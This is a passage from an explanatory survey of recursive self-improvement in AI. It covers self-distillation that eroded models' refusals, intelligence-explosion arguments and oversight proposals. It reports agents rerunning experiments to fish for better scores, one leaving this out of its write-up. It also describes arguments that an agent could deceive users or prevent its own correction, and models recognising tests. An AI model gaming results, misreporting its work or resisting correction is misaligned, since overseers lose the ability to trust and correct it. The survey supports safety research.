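A model can also lose safe behaviour when it teaches itself without any score. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studied repeated self-distillation, in which a model learns to respond without a hint as it would with one. After each update, the updated model teaches the next version.

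The experiment used two instruction-tuned models with 14 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. The models were trained on 20 harmful requests, all of which they initially refused or answered safely. The hint was a short phrase such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", neither of which made the original models more willing to comply. In each training step, the model wrote a response, and the training algorithm moved the model's word-by-word probabilities without the hint closer to its probabilities with the hint.

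Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests that did not include the training prompts. The table shows the share of requests the models complied with after training on responses written with the hint.

| Training prompts | Hint | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful requests | "Excellent" | 31% → 97% | 26% → 94% |
| 20 harmful requests | Comments from a simulated user | 31% → 64% | not tested |
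| Specially selected harmless requests | "Excellent" | 31% → 83% | 26% → 70% |

Compliance rose even though the simulated user, another language model, had instructions to accept refusals and often praised them. When the models trained on responses written without the hint, the increases were usually smaller but still substantial. As a control, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the hint "Do not help with my request", which left compliance about the same or reduced it. The effect therefore depends on the content of the hint, and repeated self-distillation does not inevitably make a model less safe.

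The results also differ from the loss of refusals under Absolute Zero, because this training never rewarded the model for completing a task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the hint slightly changes the first few words of a response and that repeated training amplifies the change. They found that the trained model differed from the original mainly in those words, where a refusal usually begins. This cannot be the full explanation, because the hints didn't increase compliance at the start, so there was no visible push towards compliance for training to amplify.

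Across six Qwen3 models, the increase in compliance grew steadily with model size. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, became slightly less compliant, while compliance in the largest, with 32 billion, rose by 64 percentage points. This is partly because the smaller models complied more often before training, which left less room for an increase. Larger models also respond more strongly to hints, so self-distillation has a larger change in behavior to train into them.

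Abdel Sadek and colleagues took the headline figures from the stage of training at which each model scored as most harmful on a separate set of test questions, after excluding stages at which too much of its output was nonsense. With enough further training, the models produced mostly nonsense. Because the figures describe the worst stage, a developer who stopped at another point might see a smaller change. Tests of mathematics and instruction-following would not have revealed the problem, because performance on them stayed intact.

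The choice of training prompts is a more important limit. Randomly chosen harmless prompts had no such effect. To find harmless prompts that did, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a model that had already become unsafe and estimated which prompts would push the original model towards the unsafe model's behaviour. A developer would be unlikely to assemble such a set by accident. Even then, the responses were less harmful than the compliance rates suggest. The two models averaged only 24% and 21% of the maximum score on StrongREJECT, which grades how harmful responses are. A developer could more easily encounter the problem by including harmful requests in self-distillation to reinforce refusals. Adding random harmless prompts to the 20 harmful ones did not prevent it.

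## Arguments about runaway self-improvement and proposals for human oversight

### The case for an explosion

The losses of safe behaviour described so far occurred in fairly small models, within one training run or a few rounds. The intelligence-explosion argument, which has four premises, concerns much stronger systems that keep building their own successors.

- If a model writes its own tasks and a program scores them, computing power becomes the main limit on training, and developers can buy more of it.
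- Skill at coding carries over to AI research, so each better model speeds up work on the next.
- Each model shapes its successor through the tasks it writes, the scores it gives or the code it changes, so errors can pass down and grow.
- People read and test at roughly the same pace every year, so their checks fall behind.

*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) made an early version of the argument. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, had become superhuman after three days of self-play without studying any human games. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side of a long dispute with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", their word for one AI system suddenly outgrowing the rest of the world. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected accumulated human knowledge and a market of specialised components to prevent such a leap. Yet AlphaGo Zero played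 better than earlier versions that had used centuries of human Go expertise, without using any of it. Yudkowsky added that progress this fast might not require self-improvement.

Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that large jumps are rare and that most innovation comes from many small gains in detailed practice. He regarded AlphaGo Zero as one more powerful but simple tool, and expected broad ability to need complicated combinations of many tools. Language models have since provided evidence for Yudkowsky's view on that point, because one fairly simple design has turned out to cover a great many subjects. But AlphaGo Zero got better only at playing Go, whereas recursive self-improvement would require it to get better at designing Go programs.

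A model can improve over many rounds of training without runaway growth. Suppose the first round adds 10 points and every later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain approaches 20 but never passes it. If each gain is r times the previous one and r is less than 1, the total stays below 10/(1 − r). Growth accelerates only if r stays above 1 or the rounds keep getting shorter.

虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improvement research, applies a similar test: whether an improved system is better at making the next improvement. It found no public evidence of this as of September 2026. The nearest case it describes is AIDE², in which an AI agent rewrites another agent's code. AIDE² produced seven successive improvements over eight days without supervision. These also helped on unfamiliar tasks, but nobody has shown that the improved agents were better at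 improving agents.

### What self-play improves

Absolute Zero offers some support for the premise about computing power. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models gained more, with coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps while the larger two kept improving. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, however, and R-Zero's models eventually got worse with more training.

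The more basic difficulty is that self-play changes a model's weights but not its training method. After 500 steps of Absolute Zero, the learning algorithm, the reward formulas and the Python checker are unchanged. The proposer comes closest to learning how to improve the system, because it learns to set more useful problems, but training it accounted for only 1.4 of the 7 points that the general-purpose 7B model gained. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a future model might learn to define how proposals become checked problems. Self-play would then change part of the training method, including part of the checking that now keeps the rewards accurate.

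Another question is whether self-play gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, examined this with Absolute Zero versions of two Qwen coding models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@100 is over 99%. Training that raises its pass@1 to 50% makes the model far more useful, but the model could already solve the problem given enough attempts.

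The self-play models did better than the original models when allowed few attempts, but worse when allowed many. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play mostly concentrates probability on solutions the original model could already find. But the drop with many attempts was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no firm evidence that self-play removes abilities. They also found that the models' outputs became steadily less varied, which leaves less to explore in later rounds.

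They go further and argue that self-play cannot reach solutions outside the base model's "support", the set of outputs to which it gives any probability. In theory this is a weak limit, because a language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. In practice the limit is stronger, because training can't reward a solution that never appears in a sample. Even so, practice on easier problems might make solutions to harder ones more likely, much as AlphaZero progressed from random moves to superhuman chess. Results from two small models can't show how far that would go in a large one.

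Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, expects a ceiling for another reason. In a podcast discussion reported in 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, he said that endless training on one base model levels off, which is why developers eventually train a new one. He also said that a self-driving loop would have to set goals, judge the results and set new goals for a long time without going off course. Yet all three researchers in the discussion thought a tenfold rise in AI researchers' productivity within two years was credible. Self-play on one model may therefore level off while AI research as a whole speeds up.

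### From coding to AI research

Coding practice carries over to other subjects. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, self-play on programs raised the 7B coding model's mathematics average by 15.2 points, whereas other models trained on human-selected coding problems gained 0.65 on average. Coding is also a large part of AI research. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) argues that AI systems can now write and check code well enough to automate a major component of the work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models can complete some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. The length of task they could handle was doubling about every 3.6 months.

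AI research involves more than writing code. The research group Epoch AI has divided the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks to rate how far AI automates each task. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests cover narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. In each of its two case studies, agents received the central question of an unpublished paper and did all the engineering without help, but the paper's original authors rejected the result.

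Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI models could invent a better training method. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of GPU time each. They compared the results with a method that people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen this method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Sol's method made training much slower, and Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15% after adjusting for this and excluding gains from rerunning experiments. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

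Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method from memory, but it still fell short of the original, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult. This is a single task, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast, so the autumn 2026 result is weak evidence of what models will be able to do a year later.

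Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI contributes to its own progress. In *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Decrypt reported that the company had found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company attributed the unusually strong Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organisational investment. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Argon's model card says the model has not reached either of Google DeepMind's warning levels for automating or accelerating AI research. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reported a later interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called recursive self-improvement a major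 factor in its recent gains.

Both statements can be true if Kavukcuoglu meant that AI now helps with much of the work, and the October report was about whether overall progress had departed from its trend. They could also differ because the situation changed over a few weeks, or because one came from a measurement and the other from an interview. Neither shows how fast the company would have moved without AI assistance, which the argument depends on.

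### Inherited errors and slow checks

Small losses can add up across generations. If each generation kept 99% of its predecessor's tendency to refuse harmful requests, about 60% would remain after fifty generations. This assumes that every loss goes in the same direction and that nobody corrects any. The experiments with wrong majority votes showed that unrelated errors can largely cancel out, while errors with a common pattern don't. Whether errors compound therefore depends on what the training consistently favours.

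The concern about slow checks has some direct support. In Owen and Bye's test, both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up left them out. The researchers caught this only by examining each submission, which used up some of the time the agents saved. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that companies also have a commercial incentive to take people out of the process, because the first to automate AI research could gain a decisive advantage.

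Oversight doesn't require someone to read every output. Shao and colleagues needed only an automated test every ten steps to detect the decline. People fail to keep up with training when no such test exists for the behaviour they care about, or when a model can recognise the test and behave differently.

### Two arguments that do not need an explosion

Zhao and colleagues ended their paper with the words "welcome to the era of experience", borrowed from *The Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton. Silver and Sutton predict that agents will learn mainly by acting in the world, with rewards based on measurable results. For example, a fitness agent might be rewarded according to the user's heart rate and sleep, and the user's feedback would adjust which measurements count.

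Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that nobody knows a reward function that would make such an agent benevolent. If the reward is a user's approval, a capable enough agent could get it by deceiving or coercing the user. Letting users correct the reward later doesn't remove the problem, because an agent that foresees the correction has a reason to prevent it.

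Byrnes's argument assumes that reinforcement learning largely determines what the agent wants, and that the agent can plan well enough to find and carry out such strategies. Current language models only partly fit the first assumption, because much of their behaviour comes from imitating human text. The argument applies more closely as developers rely more on reward and less on human examples. Byrnes thinks human compassion depends partly on innate drives, and he treats finding an equivalent reward function for machines as an open research problem. Absolute Zero's reward would not serve this purpose, because it includes nothing about people's welfare.

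Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a more sweeping claim: a society of AI agents cannot keep evolving, remain completely isolated and stay safe. They describe safety by an ideal distribution π*, which gives each possible output the probability it ought to have by human standards. If P is the system's actual distribution, its distance from safety is

D = Σ π*(z) log(π*(z)/P(z)),

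summed over all outputs z. The distance is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when the system rarely produces outputs that people would want.

The proof has two parts. The first part shows that an isolated system cannot gain information about human standards. Each new state depends only on the previous state, with no fresh information about π*, so the result follows from a standard theorem in information theory. The second part gives a reason why the information would decrease. The agents retrain on a finite sample of their own outputs, and rare safe behaviour may be missing from it. With 1,000 samples, behaviour that appears once in 1,000 outputs has about a 37% chance of being missed. The proof assumes that when neither the behaviour nor anything similar appears in the sample, the behaviour's probability tends to shrink, so it can disappear over many rounds.

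The formal result is weaker than the claim of impossibility. It shows only that isolated evolution "typically" moves towards worse safety, and only once parts of the safe behaviour have become rare. With 10,000 samples, the chance of missing the behaviour in the example falls to about 1 in 20,000. The proof also covers agents that learn by imitating their own samples, whereas Absolute Zero learns from rewards. And D counts any loss of variety as a loss of safety, so a system that gave every request the same polite refusal would be far from π* even though it would harm nobody. The argument still supports a sensible warning that nothing in a closed loop maintains safe behaviour unless someone adds something to do so.

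Wang, Li and colleagues also ran two self-evolving systems built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In the one trained by reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of responses to 50 harmful requests, each combined with text designed to defeat safeguards, rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Truthfulness also fell. Both systems were closed, so the experiment doesn't show that outside feedback would have prevented the decline. Their other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents praised an invented religion and discussed destroying civilisation. This is a poor test of the theory because talking on Moltbook doesn't retrain the agents, and a user's post started at least one of the exchanges.

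### Checks between rounds

Safety retraining and circuit anchoring try to restore or protect one known behaviour. Other proposals concern where people should intervene. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that reviewers inspect a sample of the generated data before each round of training, and that developers return to the last approved version if the system drifts too far. Reviewing the data has a serious weakness. Shao and colleagues found only ordinary programming exercises in an Absolute Zero run whose model became less safe, so a reviewer could have approved every task. Testing the model's behaviour between rounds would have revealed more.

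Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, automate part of the checking with drift limits. In their system, Qwen3-8B answers a task and then revises its answer for up to 20 cycles. Software compares each revision with the original answer and combines four distances into a Goal Drift Index:

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary.

"Distribution" here means how the model's recent answers, taken together, have shifted from earlier ones. Distances of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, in that order, give an index of about 0.36, below the limit of 0.44. If the distance in meaning rose to 0.6, the index would reach 0.47 and the process would stop. It also stops if quality levels off, if a relapse looks likely, or if an answer breaks all of its task's explicit rules.

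Across 189 tasks, average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in coding and from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics. On questions that test truthfulness, it rose only from 0.678 to 0.704, and there were 170 rule violations, 91 of them fabrications. Average drift on those questions was 0.354, well within the limit. The drift index measures how much an answer has changed, and a fabricated answer may differ little from an honest one.

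Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same process without the safeguards, so their benefit is unknown. The system also revises answers through prompts instead of retraining the model. In self-play training, an index calculated on coding answers could stay low even if the model stopped refusing requests for malware, because the index would not include its responses to those requests. Sahoo and colleagues offer human verification between cycles only as an option for high-stakes uses. Otherwise, they recommend reviewing the logs every 10 to 20 cycles, although a typical run settled after eight or nine. They acknowledge that the method fails if the original model is already misaligned or if a model learns to evade detection.

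### Human data, joint research and waiting periods

Another approach adds a small amount of human data back into training. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, the model that invents problems is given a few human-labelled examples each time, and the model that solves them practises on a mixture of human and generated problems. With an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, this beat R-Zero by 3 points in mathematics and roughly matched a method that used about twenty times as much human data. The approach needs little human data to keep self-play on useful subjects and slow its decline. However, the examples teach reasoning and the reported gains are in reasoning, so there is no evidence yet that they preserve refusals or honesty. Human examples of safe behaviour might, but someone would have to choose them for that purpose and test the result.

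Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster propose in *AI and Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) that developers build systems that are good at doing AI research with people, from forming ideas to running experiments, instead of systems that replace the researchers. They argue that this would be faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement. Weston's support is notable because he helped create self-rewarding language models. The proposal's main weakness is that it depends on people remaining useful. As long as human judgement improves the research, a company has a commercial reason to keep researchers involved. If they became the slowest part of the process, the incentive that Transformer describes would favour removing them, and the proposal has no mechanism to stop that.

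Companies can also slow down deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This gives staff time to test a model before it influences the next one.

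Such a pause is only as useful as the tests run during it, and two weeks may be too short to find a subtle fault. It is also voluntary and applies to only one company. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.
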